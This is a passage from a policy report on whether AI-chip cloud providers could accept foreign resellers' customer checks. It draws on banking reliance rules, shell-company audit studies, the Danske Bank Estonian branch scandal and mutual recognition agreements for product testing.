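FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of a manual for US bank examiners, lists the federal functional regulators as the Federal Reserve, three other regulators of banks and credit unions, and the commissions that regulate securities and futures trading. A bank in London or Singapore that answers only to its national regulator therefore does not qualify, however strict that regulator is. The New York branch of a foreign bank could still qualify if one of the US agencies regulated it.

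Affiliates must meet the same conditions. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, issued by FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime unit) and banking regulators, states that the identification rule does not apply to any part of a bank outside the United States. So an American bank appears unable to rely formally even on its own foreign subsidiary, unless a US agency also regulates that subsidiary directly. An EU bank could rely on its foreign subsidiary under the group route.

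American banks can still use foreign evidence. When the US Treasury and the banking regulators issued the rule in 2003, they let each bank decide which foreign governments' identity documents to trust. They also confirmed that a bank could use an agent, such as a car dealer arranging a loan, to verify a customer. An American bank could therefore accept a French passport, and might hire a French company to inspect it. But it could not meet the American requirement with a check that a French bank had made for its own purposes.

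### Which conditions would work for compute providers

In the cross-border rental example, the provider in C is like the bank that relies on a check, and the reseller in B is like the bank that made it.

| Condition in banking | What it would mean in the example | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance covers identity, ownership and purpose | The provider uses these parts of the reseller's file | Yes, though the purpose may only be the customer's own statement |
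| The relying firm gets the information immediately | The reseller sends the details before the company from A uses the chips | Yes, by contract |
| Documents are available on request | The reseller sends copies by a fixed deadline | Yes, by contract, if privacy law in B permits it |
| A supervisor oversees the firm that made the check | A regulator in B inspects the reseller's customer checks | Not without a comparable supervisor in B |
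| The firm follows an accepted standard | B's rules match an international standard or are equivalent to C's | There is no international standard; C could compare the rules itself |
| The government considers country risk | C decides whether resellers in B are acceptable | C could decide, but without international evaluations to draw on |
| The relying firm monitors the customer and stays responsible | The provider watches its chips and answers to C's regulator | Yes, if C's law imposes these duties |

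The conditions that two companies can write into a contract would be the easiest to copy, although banking deadlines may be too long. If the provider requested documents on the first day of the 30-day rental and the reseller took five working days to send them, the company from A could have used the 2,000 chips for a week, almost a quarter of the rental. For large orders, a provider might reasonably demand the documents in advance.

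Banks cannot create official supervision by contract. Under the FFIEC manual, US examiners sample accounts opened since their last visit, including some that the bank considers higher risk, and check whether the bank obtained the required information before opening each one. They also review the bank's procedures for relying on other institutions. These examinations give some assurance to a foreign bank that relies on an American one.

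Compute providers have no comparable international network of supervisors. India and China have authorities that enforce their registration rules, but those rules serve domestic purposes and do not follow a common standard. A provider in C could inspect a reseller's files itself, but it would be doing the supervisor's job, and a small provider might find it cheaper to check the customer again.

The American requirement that both institutions have the same customer would cause a further difficulty, because the provider in C has a contract only with the reseller. The FATF's wording is more flexible. It requires the relying institution to be forming a relationship with the customer, but says only that the other firm will usually have one already. A cloud rule would have to state whether the company using the chips counts as the provider's customer. If it did not, the provider might have no duty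 to check the company, and so no reason to rely on the reseller's check.

Relying on the company's bank in country A would be one way around the lack of a cloud supervisor. The bank has a supervisor, and has probably already verified the company's registration and beneficial owners under rules based on the FATF standard. C would need to pass a new law to allow reliance on the bank, because the existing reliance rules are for firms that are themselves subject to anti-money-laundering duties. The bank would also have to agree to share its file, and might want payment or protection from liability. Even then, the bank would have asked why the company wanted an account, and the answer would reveal little about why it wants 2,000 AI chips. The bank's file, like the reseller's, also might not show the chain of parent companies.

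### Who would answer for a wrong check

Suppose the company from A gives the reseller a forged share register that conceals a parent company in China. The reseller accepts it, and the provider in C relies on the reseller's file. C's law prohibits the rental, but the provider discovers the parent only after the company has finished training its model.

Under a rule like the FATF's or the EU's, the provider would have to answer to C's regulator, because ultimate responsibility stays with the firm that relied on the check. Under the EU's rule, the firm that made the check also keeps its own legal duties, including reporting suspicious transactions and keeping records. By analogy, B's regulator could penalise the reseller if the reseller had broken B's rules, and the provider might sue the reseller for breach of contract. Recommendation 17 does not specify how severely C should punish a provider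 that had met every condition and was still deceived.

This arrangement gives the provider a good reason to choose its resellers carefully. It also makes reliance less attractive, because a provider that may have to pay for someone else's mistake might repeat the check.

The American rule gives banks more protection than the FATF standard does, but for a much smaller group of institutions. The US Treasury and the banking regulators stated in 2003 that a bank "will not be held responsible" for failures by the institution it relied on if its reliance was reasonable and it had obtained the necessary contract and certifications. If any condition is missing, the bank remains solely responsible for applying its own programme to the customer. A bank also remains responsible for the work of its agents.

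The United States can excuse the relying bank because US agencies regulate the institution that made the mistake, and the regulators said in 2003 that they expected to share information and cooperate in checking compliance. If C excused its provider in the same way, the only company left to punish would be the reseller in B. C could refuse to accept that reseller's files in future, but it would probably have to depend on B to fine or inspect the reseller.

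## Has reliance on foreign customer checks worked in finance?

There is little direct evidence on whether reliance on foreign customer checks has worked. Governments evaluate each other's rules on reliance, but the published ratings do not cover how often banks use foreign checks or how many of those checks are wrong. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. Most countries have adequate laws on customer checks, but few supervise compliance effectively, and when researchers posed as customers, many firms ignored the rules.

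### How countries evaluate one another

The members of the FATF and its nine regional partner bodies review each other through "mutual evaluations". Experts from several governments study a country's laws, visit it to question officials and companies, and publish a report with two sets of ratings.

Evaluators give each country 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each FATF recommendation, based on whether it has the necessary laws, regulations and institutions. Another 11 ratings cover effectiveness, meaning whether the system gets results. For example, evaluators check whether supervisors make banks follow the rules and whether the authorities can find out who owns a company. A country needs a "high" or "substantial" rating to count as effective. A "moderate" rating means it needs major improvements.

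The FATF scores a country's laws separately from their effectiveness because a country can pass a law without enforcing it. Its evaluations concentrated on laws until the round that started in 2013, which introduced the effectiveness ratings.

### Good laws and weak results

In a review of 120 jurisdictions, the FATF (2022) found a wide gap between the two.

| Area | Satisfactory laws | Effective in practice |
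|---|---|---|
| Average across all areas | 76% | 21% |
| Supervision | 68% for financial institutions, 42% for other businesses | 10% |
| Preventive measures by companies | 81% for customer due diligence | 3% |
| Transparency of ownership | 52% | 9% |

The 76 percent figure was up from 36 percent in 2012. It is an average across the recommendations, so it does not mean that three quarters of countries met all 40.

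About 82 percent of countries had satisfactory rules on relying on other firms' checks, which FATF Recommendation 17 covers. Reliance has no separate effectiveness rating and is assessed as part of preventive measures. Only 3 percent of countries did well in that category, and none of them were FATF members.

The 3 percent figure understates how well banks did, because the rating also covers estate agents, lawyers and other businesses that generally did much worse. In a sample of 59 countries, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72 percent of cases, compared with only 6 percent for firms that set up companies and trusts. But many banks treated customer checks as a formality. Marcus Pleyer, then president of the FATF, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach" (quoted in Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022,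 *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*).

An accepting country's list of partners would depend heavily on which ratings it used. About 97 of the 120 countries would qualify if it required satisfactory laws on customer due diligence, but only about 12 would if it required effective supervision, and three or four if it required effective preventive measures.

The ratings can also be out of date, since some of the evaluations in the 2022 review were already several years old. Countries often prepared for the evaluations at the last minute. Nearly two thirds of the 59 countries in the sample had finished their assessment of money-laundering risks within a year of the evaluators' visit.

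The FATF has tried to address these problems in its fifth round of evaluations, which is now under way. It says it will evaluate countries more often, concentrate on their biggest risks and follow up on specific actions. Most countries have not yet been evaluated in this round, so the 2022 review is still the broadest account of results.

### Posing as customers

Evaluators depend heavily on what officials and companies choose to show them. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe a more direct test. They posed as customers and emailed incorporation firms, which register companies on behalf of others. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking for shell companies, which have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. Shell companies are legal and often have legitimate uses, but if the incorporation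 firm never identifies its customer, the police may not be able to find out who controls the company.

The researchers invented 21 consultants. Each wanted confidentiality, lower taxes and limited liability, and nearly all asked what identity documents the firm would need. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. To suggest corruption, the researchers used a consultant from a country such as Uzbekistan who worked on government procurement. To suggest terrorist financing, they used one from a country such as Lebanon or Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random to measure the effect of each.

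To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any.

The following figures come from the researchers' counts for their international sample, which included only 63 American firms.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Received a reply | Replies asking for certified ID | Replies asking for no ID |
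|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| Mentioned FATF rules | 391 | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 50% | 32% | 15% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 50% | 28% | 12% |
| Suggested corruption | 429 | 46% | 33% | 19% |
| Suggested terrorist financing | 425 | 42% | 37% | 13% |

Firms were less likely to reply to the riskier customers, but those that did reply asked them for certified documents about as often as they asked a Dane or a New Zealander. This comparison is rough, because the firms that answered a suspicious email may differ from those that answered an ordinary one. The researchers also sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had not replied. Most ignored that too, so their silence was probably not a sign of caution.

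American firms did especially badly. In a separate US sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents.

The researchers stopped before buying the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later, but that seems unlikely to have changed the results much. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an earlier study, one of the researchers pursued 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its requirements.

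### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Findley and colleagues report that firms in tax havens were stricter than firms elsewhere, contrary to what many governments might have expected. A customer looking for an untraceable company would have had to approach, on average, more than 25 firms in tax havens, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD.

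Rich countries did worse than developing ones by some counts but not by others. Allred and colleagues found that 51 percent of replies from OECD firms fell short of full compliance, compared with 56 percent from firms in developing countries and 36 percent from firms in tax havens. The havens had been under strong international pressure to reform, and incorporation is a more important business for them. In the United States, by contrast, anyone could sell shell companies without a licence or an inspection.

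A country's average also matters less than it might seem, because customers can choose whom to approach. In the international sample, 8.4 percent of emails led to an offer of a company with no identification. If each email had the same independent chance of success, a customer who sent 30 would have had about a 93 percent chance of at least one such offer:

1 − (1 − 0.084)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.93

Cloud customers could shop around in the same way. If country C accepted files from every reseller in country B, a customer with something to hide would look for B's laxest reseller. C would need to know the quality of the worst resellers' checks as well as the average quality.

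The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 and found no improvement. About 10 percent of approaches led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent in the first round. The two rounds covered different groups of firms, so the small increase may not be real.

Researchers also approached banks, which governments supervise more closely. They contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, if they distinguished between them at all. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests that the banks were following routines rather than weighing profit against risk.

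### How much can written law predict?

Allred and colleagues compared the incorporation firms' behaviour with the FATF's older ratings of their countries. The ratings for two recommendations on customer due diligence did not significantly predict whether firms asked for proper documents. The rating for transparency of ownership did, but it explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

These ratings predate the FATF's scoring of effectiveness, so the result does not mean that its newer effectiveness ratings are equally poor guides. Findley and colleagues also used a broader index of the law, covering bank secrecy, due diligence, ownership rules and several other areas. It did better, explaining about 17 percent of the variation between countries. Among the major centres, the United States had by far the largest gap between its laws and its firms' behaviour.

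C's regulator would therefore learn something about B's resellers by reading B's laws, but not nearly enough to accept their files. It could learn more by testing some resellers itself, for instance by posing as a customer.

The problem also affects the documents in a cloud customer's file. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers check companies against government registries, but a registry may contain unverified information supplied by the company itself. Findley and colleagues found an owner in the British register named "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". Britain has since begun to require owners and directors to verify their identities. In a country without such a requirement, a reseller could copy the registry entry accurately and still not know who owned its customer.

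### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

One of the best-documented failures took place inside a single bank. Danske Bank, the largest in Denmark, acquired an Estonian subsidiary when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007, and turned the subsidiary into a branch in 2008. The branch had thousands of customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries.

*Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) gives the results of an investigation that the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle led for the bank. About 10,000 customers in this portfolio had accounts at some point between 2007 and 2015, and about €200 billion flowed through the branch. By the time of the report, the investigators had examined some 6,200 customers and considered the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but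 could not give an accurate figure.

Danske's head office in Copenhagen long believed that the branch was managing these risks properly, but it had little way of knowing. The branch had its own computer system, so the group's customer and transaction monitoring did not cover it. Many of the customer files were in Estonian or Russian. In 2008 Danske abandoned a plan to move its Baltic business to the group's system because it would cost too much. Head office realised only in early 2014, after a whistleblower and internal auditors had raised the alarm, that the branch knew too little about its customers, their owners and the sources of their money.

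The supervisors had received warnings much earlier. Under EU rules, the Estonian supervisor was responsible for money-laundering controls at the branch, and the Danish supervisor, the Danish FSA, was responsible for the whole group. According to the Danish FSA's own account (2019), Russia's central bank warned it about some of the Estonian customers in 2007. The Danish FSA asked Danske, whose head of legal affairs and chief auditor replied that there was no problem. In 2012 the Estonian supervisor expressed concern, and the Danish FSA asked Danske for a detailed description of the branch's procedures. After reviewing it, the Danish FSA provisionally concluded that the controls were satisfactory.

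In 2013, after another Russian warning, the Estonian supervisor examined the branch's records on the customers concerned and found no significant breaches. A year later it inspected the branch twice and found serious weaknesses. The Danish FSA says that branch employees had, by all accounts, been hiding violations from both head office and the Estonian supervisor. The Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, defended its role in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018), arguing that the bank's investigation confirmed what the supervisor had found in its own proceedings.

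American banks also depended on Danske. Foreign banks often make dollar payments through accounts at American banks. The American bank knows the foreign bank but may know little about the customers whose money it moves. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the American banks asked about the Estonian branch's customers, controls and monitoring. Danske knew by February 2014 at the latest that the controls were inadequate, but lied about them to keep its access to dollars. It processed $160 billion through American banks for the Estonian branch's non-resident customers. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

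The first link to fail was between the branch and head office, which accepted the branch's assurances without being able to see the transactions behind them. Head office then gave similar assurances to the Danish FSA and the American banks, and from 2014 it knew that those it gave the American banks were false. Each institution could say someone else had looked at the customers, but much of the information came from the same branch.

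A compute provider in C would be in a similar position to the American banks, because it would deal only with the reseller. If the provider only asked the reseller to describe its procedures, it might get the kind of answer that Danske gave. It would do better to pick some customers itself and ask for their files, although the Estonian supervisor's 2013 review showed that files can be misleading too.

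### The EU's list of equivalent countries

For several years, EU countries shared a list of foreign countries whose anti-money-laundering rules they presumed to be as good as their own. The EU's Third Money Laundering Directive, adopted in 2005, let banks rely on customer checks by supervised firms in countries with equivalent requirements. It also allowed simpler checks on customers that were banks in such countries. Member states had to judge which countries qualified, and they agreed on the list to avoid reaching different answers. By 2012 it included Australia, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

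The list was not legally binding, and a place on it created only a presumption. A bank still had to make stricter checks if a customer seemed risky. Member states could revise the list in light of FATF evaluations, which were then mainly about laws.

The EU abandoned this approach in its 2015 directive, and banks now have to judge most countries for themselves. The European Commission's 2013 proposal had explained that customer checks were becoming more closely tied to risk, so it made less sense to exempt firms purely because of where they were. For example, one Swiss bank might serve local shopkeepers while another serves the families of foreign politicians.

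The American results in the shell-company experiment illustrate the Commission's point about geography. The United States was on the EU's list while many of its incorporation firms were offering companies to people they had not identified. EU banks could not have relied on those firms, which had no supervisor, but a country's place on the list did not reflect such differences among its firms. The Commission's reason was not that banks in the listed countries had been caught making bad checks.

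For cloud customers, C could limit this problem by recognising a particular group of supervised resellers in B instead of B as a whole. C would still have to check that B's regulator was supervising them.

### The case for accepting foreign checks anyway

Most of this evidence is about bad checks, not what happens when someone relies on them. The incorporation firms were dealing with their own customers. The usual alternative to accepting a foreign check is for another company to repeat it, and the experiment with banks gives little reason to think the second company would do much better.

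Repetition helps most when the second company has its own source of information. If two firms each failed to ask for identification 22 percent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail with the same customer only about 5 percent of the time:

0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05

But the second firm's check might add almost nothing if that firm only asked the first for its opinion or accepted the same forged document. The American banks asked the right questions, but they got their answers from Danske itself.

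It may also be that banks rarely use formal reliance, since they usually stay responsible for any mistakes. If so, the lack of well-known scandals about it would be weak evidence that it works.

Danske's failure took place inside one bank, and no country had formally accepted another's customer checks, so it is not a direct test of recognition. It is also only one case, so it cannot show how often such arrangements fail. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The branch and head office belonged to the same company, both countries were applying EU directives, and their supervisors were in contact. The easier terms for reliance within a group assume that the parent company controls its branches, but Danske did not control this one. Unrelated companies in countries with different laws would have even less control over one another.

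Repeated checks can also harm honest customers. Some banks respond to the expense and legal risk by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers or withdrawing from entire countries, which is known as de-risking. The European Banking Authority identified this as a concern in 2021 and issued guidelines on it in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2024). Danske announced in 2018 that it would limit its Baltic business to subsidiaries of Nordic customers and large international companies with strong Nordic links, which excluded many ordinary local companies that had done nothing wrong.

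Compute providers could make the same calculation. Suppose a provider in C earns $60,000 a year from resellers in a small country, but would have to spend $100,000 a year to investigate them and their customers properly. The provider would probably stop serving that country, and a university or start-up there might lose access to AI chips even if nobody suspected it of wrongdoing. If C's regulator assessed the country's supervision once on behalf of all C's providers, each provider's costs might fall enough for it to stay.

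## What do agreements to accept foreign product tests show?

Governments have accepted foreign product tests for decades, mostly where the importing country kept its own rules and its regulator was willing to let others check products. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's tests and inspections in six sectors, but the agreement did not work as planned in three of them. For one of these, inspections of medicine factories, it began to work only in 2017.

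These agreements cover radios, medicines and machines, so they are only an analogy for checks on cloud customers.

### Whose rules does the laboratory apply?

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a country's rules. Exporters normally need certification from a body in the destination country even if they already have it at home, according to the European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023). Governments have two main ways to spare exporters the second certification.

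In the first design, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. A German laboratory might test a radio against American limits on interference, and the United States would accept the result. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a paper from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, considers such an agreement for machinery and electrical equipment. Neither side would have to change its product requirements or treat the other's as equivalent.

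In the second design, the importing country accepts the foreign rules as well. Most goods that a company can legally sell in Australia can also be sold in New Zealand, and vice versa, even if the two countries' standards differ. The United States and the EU made an agreement of this kind in 2004 for some kinds of ship's equipment. Both already followed International Maritime Organization conventions, so their rules were very similar.

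The first design is easier to agree on because the importing country only has to trust the laboratory's competence. The second saves companies more work, but it requires the countries' rules to be similar and stay similar.

For cloud customers, under the first design, the reseller in country B would check the company from country A against country C's rules, under the supervision of B's authorities. If C required information about owners with 10 percent of the company, or about the whole chain of parent companies, the reseller would ask for it. The company would still hand over its documents only once, but a reseller buying from data centres in five countries would have to learn five sets of rules.

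### How a certificate becomes trusted abroad

A regulator cannot visit every foreign laboratory, so it often relies on accreditation, the formal confirmation that a testing, certifying or auditing body is competent. Most countries have a national accreditation body, whose assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and watch it carry out tests.

The accreditation bodies then evaluate one another. Experts from several countries review a national body's procedures and accompany its assessors on visits. If the body passes, the other members of its regional group agree to treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. The regional groups are also evaluated, at the start and then every four years, according to IAAC, the group for the Americas.

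ILAC, mainly for laboratories, and IAF, for certification bodies, used to run recognition at the global level. In 2019 they decided to merge, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over their work on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, the new organisation admitted 156 accreditation bodies as members in 2025.

Shared evaluation saves a great deal of work. If each of the 156 bodies had to assess all the others itself, they would need more than 24,000 assessments:

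156 × 155 = 24,180

Under the shared system, each body needs only one evaluation per cycle, and the others use the result. But an evaluation covers a body's general competence, not every certificate that depends on it. Regulators can still refuse a certificate from an accredited laboratory if their law requires something else.

### Six sectors in 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* had a general framework and six annexes, one for each sector. Most of it followed the first design. The results differed according to which American agency was in charge.

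| Sector | American agency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Federal Communications Commission | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Stalled |
| Medicine factory inspections | Food and Drug Administration | Stalled until 2017 |
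| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration | Stalled |

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither disturbs other equipment nor stops working because of ordinary interference. Laboratories measure this with instruments, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. The Federal Communications Commission was also handing routine approvals to private certification bodies at the time, so accepting European bodies was only a small further step.

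The Occupational Safety and Health Administration was less flexible. For many kinds of electrical equipment, American employers may use only products approved by a laboratory that the agency recognises. European laboratories still had to apply individually for this recognition through the agency's usual procedure, so the annex did little to ease their access to the American market.

For medical devices, the two sides planned a trial period in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would compare European bodies' reports with its own work. They never moved on to accepting those reports routinely. Even under the plan, the FDA would have made the final decision on whether a device could go on sale.

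The United States later signed a parallel *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It covers only telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational boats, the three sectors where mutual recognition had worked with the EU.

An agreement on cloud checks could stall for the same reason as the electrical safety annex. If trade officials promised that American data centres could use files from B, the promise would have little effect unless the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the American remote-access rule, accepted them.

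### Nearly three decades of work on medicine factories

Regulators inspect medicine factories to see whether they follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as hygiene, equipment and record-keeping. The 1998 agreement was supposed to let the United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections, but the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) says the two sides "never fully implemented" that part.

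The EU and the FDA tried again in 2014 to recognize each other's inspections. EU inspectorates already audited one another, and FDA officials went along to observe. The FDA also assessed the inspectorates' laws and procedures, while the EU assessed the FDA. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA's inspections of certain human medicines were equivalent to its own.

In return, the FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, although all EU countries apply the same basic manufacturing rules. Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with a first group that included France, Italy and Spain. Germany followed in June 2019, and Slovakia was the last, on 11 July. The FDA needed five years to assess all 28 member states, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

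The FDA finished assessing every member state four days before the deadline of 15 July 2019. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported at the time that the agreement allowed termination if the FDA missed the deadline, though the date could move if an inspectorate had sent in its documents late.

Companies also had to wait for one of the main benefits until the FDA recognised Slovakia's inspectorate, the last one in the EU. Before that, importers in the EU had to retest each batch of American medicine. They can now skip this if the manufacturer made and tested the batch in the United States and certified the results.

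Other products took longer. The two sides had planned to consider veterinary medicines by July 2019, and human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma by July 2022, according to RAPS. Recognition for veterinary medicines began in May 2023 with 16 EU countries, and the FDA finished assessing the rest in May 2026. As of June 2026, vaccines and plasma medicines were still not covered, nor were experimental medicines or advanced treatments such as gene therapies. The agreement excludes human blood, tissues and organs altogether.

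Both sides also kept the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time. A country that accepts another's verification of cloud customers could insist on a similar right to inspect the customer files.

A recent extension is closer to the cloud example, where the customer comes from a third country. Since October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, for example of a factory in India. They decide case by case, based on risk, and may postpone their own inspection if the FDA's report is good enough.

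The medicine inspectorates had a large advantage over cloud regulators because they had inspected factories for decades and could show each other their reports. If B had only just begun to supervise its resellers, C would have few inspections to examine.

### Accepting only the simpler security certificates

Countries can also limit recognition to the less demanding checks. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. It has seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL 1 to EAL 7). Evaluators examine a product more thoroughly at higher levels, but a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure.

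Under an arrangement dating from 2000, the participating countries recognised each other's certificates up to EAL 4. In 2014 they replaced it with the current Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which generally recognises certificates only up to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. The current arrangement also covers certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that experts from several countries write together for one type of product, such as disk encryption.

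The participants therefore narrowed general recognition after 14 years. At higher levels, evaluators look more closely at a product's design and must use more judgement, so laboratories in different countries may not be equally strict. The shared profiles reduce this problem by specifying what to test.

A country can accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined the agreement on these terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country that has data centres but no system for checking cloud customers could likewise accept other countries' customer files, though it would have nothing to offer its partners in return.

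C could also copy the limit on levels by accepting B's checks for small rentals and repeating them for large ones. This would reduce the damage from a bad check. But large rentals probably need the most expensive checks, and C's providers would still have to pay for those.

### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

The agreement between Switzerland and the EU follows the second design, because it depends on the two sides having equivalent rules. It covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76 percent of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). A Swiss company in these sectors needs only one conformity assessment to sell in both markets.

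On 26 May 2021 the EU began to apply stricter rules on medical devices. Switzerland adopted matching rules on the same day, but the two sides also had to update the agreement to recognise the new rules as equivalent. The EU refused to update it fully unless Switzerland accepted a broader treaty on how it would follow EU law. That treaty, under negotiation since 2014, also covered matters such as the free movement of workers and state aid.

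The EU offered a temporary arrangement for devices that already had certificates, but the two sides did not agree on it in time. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) announced that the EU would no longer accept certificates from Swiss bodies, including those already issued. Swiss manufacturers also had to appoint a representative inside the EU. The Commission did not suggest that the Swiss bodies had done poor work.

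To avoid shortages, Switzerland continued to accept devices certified in the EU. But it lost access to the EU's joint system for monitoring devices on the market, which made it harder for Swiss authorities to get information about unsafe ones.

Recognition still had not resumed by early December 2026. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reports that Switzerland and the EU signed a package of agreements on 2 March, including an update of the recognition agreement. Under the package, Switzerland would have to keep its rules in line with the EU's, and either side could take a dispute to arbitration. The upper house of the Swiss parliament backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). The lower house planned to debate it in its winter session, from 30 November to 18 December.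 Its committees disagreed about what kind of referendum should follow, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026).

Cloud recognition could be at least as vulnerable, because governments treat advanced chips as a matter of national security. C might stop accepting B's files because of a dispute over tariffs, or because B refused to join its restrictions on Chinese companies. The first design would offer some protection. If C changed its rules, B's resellers would have to ask new questions, but no new finding of equivalence would be needed. This would not protect B from a government that wanted to use recognition as leverage.

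### The cost of losing recognition

The Swiss case is also a rare example of recognition ending. In *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte* (2025), a study for the Swiss government, Eichler, Apreda and colleagues interviewed 14 manufacturers and 12 importers. They chose interviews to separate the cost of losing recognition from the cost of stricter EU rules that took effect at the same time.

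| | One-off cost | Continuing cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss manufacturers, as a share of export sales | 0.3–0.7% | 0.10–0.14% |
| Importers, as a share of import sales | 0.6–0.7% | 0.3–0.4% |

A manufacturer with exports of 10 million Swiss francs would therefore have paid 30,000 to 70,000 francs at first, and then 10,000 to 14,000 a year. Small and medium-sized companies suffered more than large ones. Some products disappeared from the Swiss market, but buyers could usually find substitutes, and the researchers found no critical effects on patient safety. They caution that their sample was small, that companies chose whether to take part, and that some had an interest in exaggerating their costs.

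These costs were much lower than the industry had expected. On the day recognition ended, the trade association Swiss Medtech estimated the continuing cost at 75 million francs a year, or 1.4 percent of exports to the EU. That is at least ten times the later estimate for manufacturers, although the two may measure exports slightly differently.

Studies of trade find larger effects. A report for the European Commission cites estimates that mutual recognition agreements raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 percent, and the probability that small and medium-sized companies export by up to 50 percent. Both sets of results could be right, because a modest cost may be enough to keep a small company out of a foreign market, and interviews with companies that stayed in the market would not reveal this. The trade estimates may also be too high if governments tend to sign agreements with countries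 where trade is already growing.

Countries outside a recognition agreement do not always share its gains. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that these agreements generally promote trade unless they contain restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefits to goods made in the participating countries. A cloud agreement would have a similar limit if C accepted B's checks only on customers from B. The company from A would then gain nothing, even though B's reseller had checked it in the same way as customers from B.

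### Why a customer is harder to test than a radio

Testing one radio gives some information about thousands of others because they share a design, which stays the same after the test. A cloud customer, unlike a radio, can prepare for a check, forge documents and choose the reseller that asks the fewest questions. It can also change owners the day after passing, without altering anything the provider can see.

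A failed product test is also easier to remedy. A manufacturer whose radio causes too much interference can redesign it and try again, but a company that C excludes because of its Chinese parent can qualify only if its ownership changes, so it has more reason to hide the parent.

Manufacturers do sometimes cheat. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars had passed official tests in both Europe and the United States, so repeating the laboratory test in a second country had not exposed the fraud. Researchers in West Virginia helped to uncover it by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Similarly, C would be more likely to find a hidden parent if it used a source that the company from A did not control, such as the parent's own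 corporate filings.

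## What happens when one state rules another's laws equivalent?

When a government rules another country's laws equivalent to its own, companies from that country can do some business under their home laws instead of complying with both countries' laws. The government that made the ruling can attach conditions, set an expiry date or withdraw it, even for reasons unrelated to the quality of the other country's laws. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse, although it had found that they met every legal test. Courts can also end an arrangement, and the EU's top court has twice struck down decisions that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States.

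These rulings concern financial markets and data protection, so they are only an analogy for checks on cloud customers.

### How the EU decides

The European Commission can rule another country's financial rules equivalent only where a specific EU law allows it, and only for what that law covers. A country may therefore have equivalence for its insurers but not for its stock exchanges. According to its *What the EU is doing and why*, the Commission must verify that the foreign rules are legally binding, that authorities supervise companies effectively, and that the rules achieve the same results as the EU's. It usually takes technical advice from the EU's authority for banking, securities or insurance.

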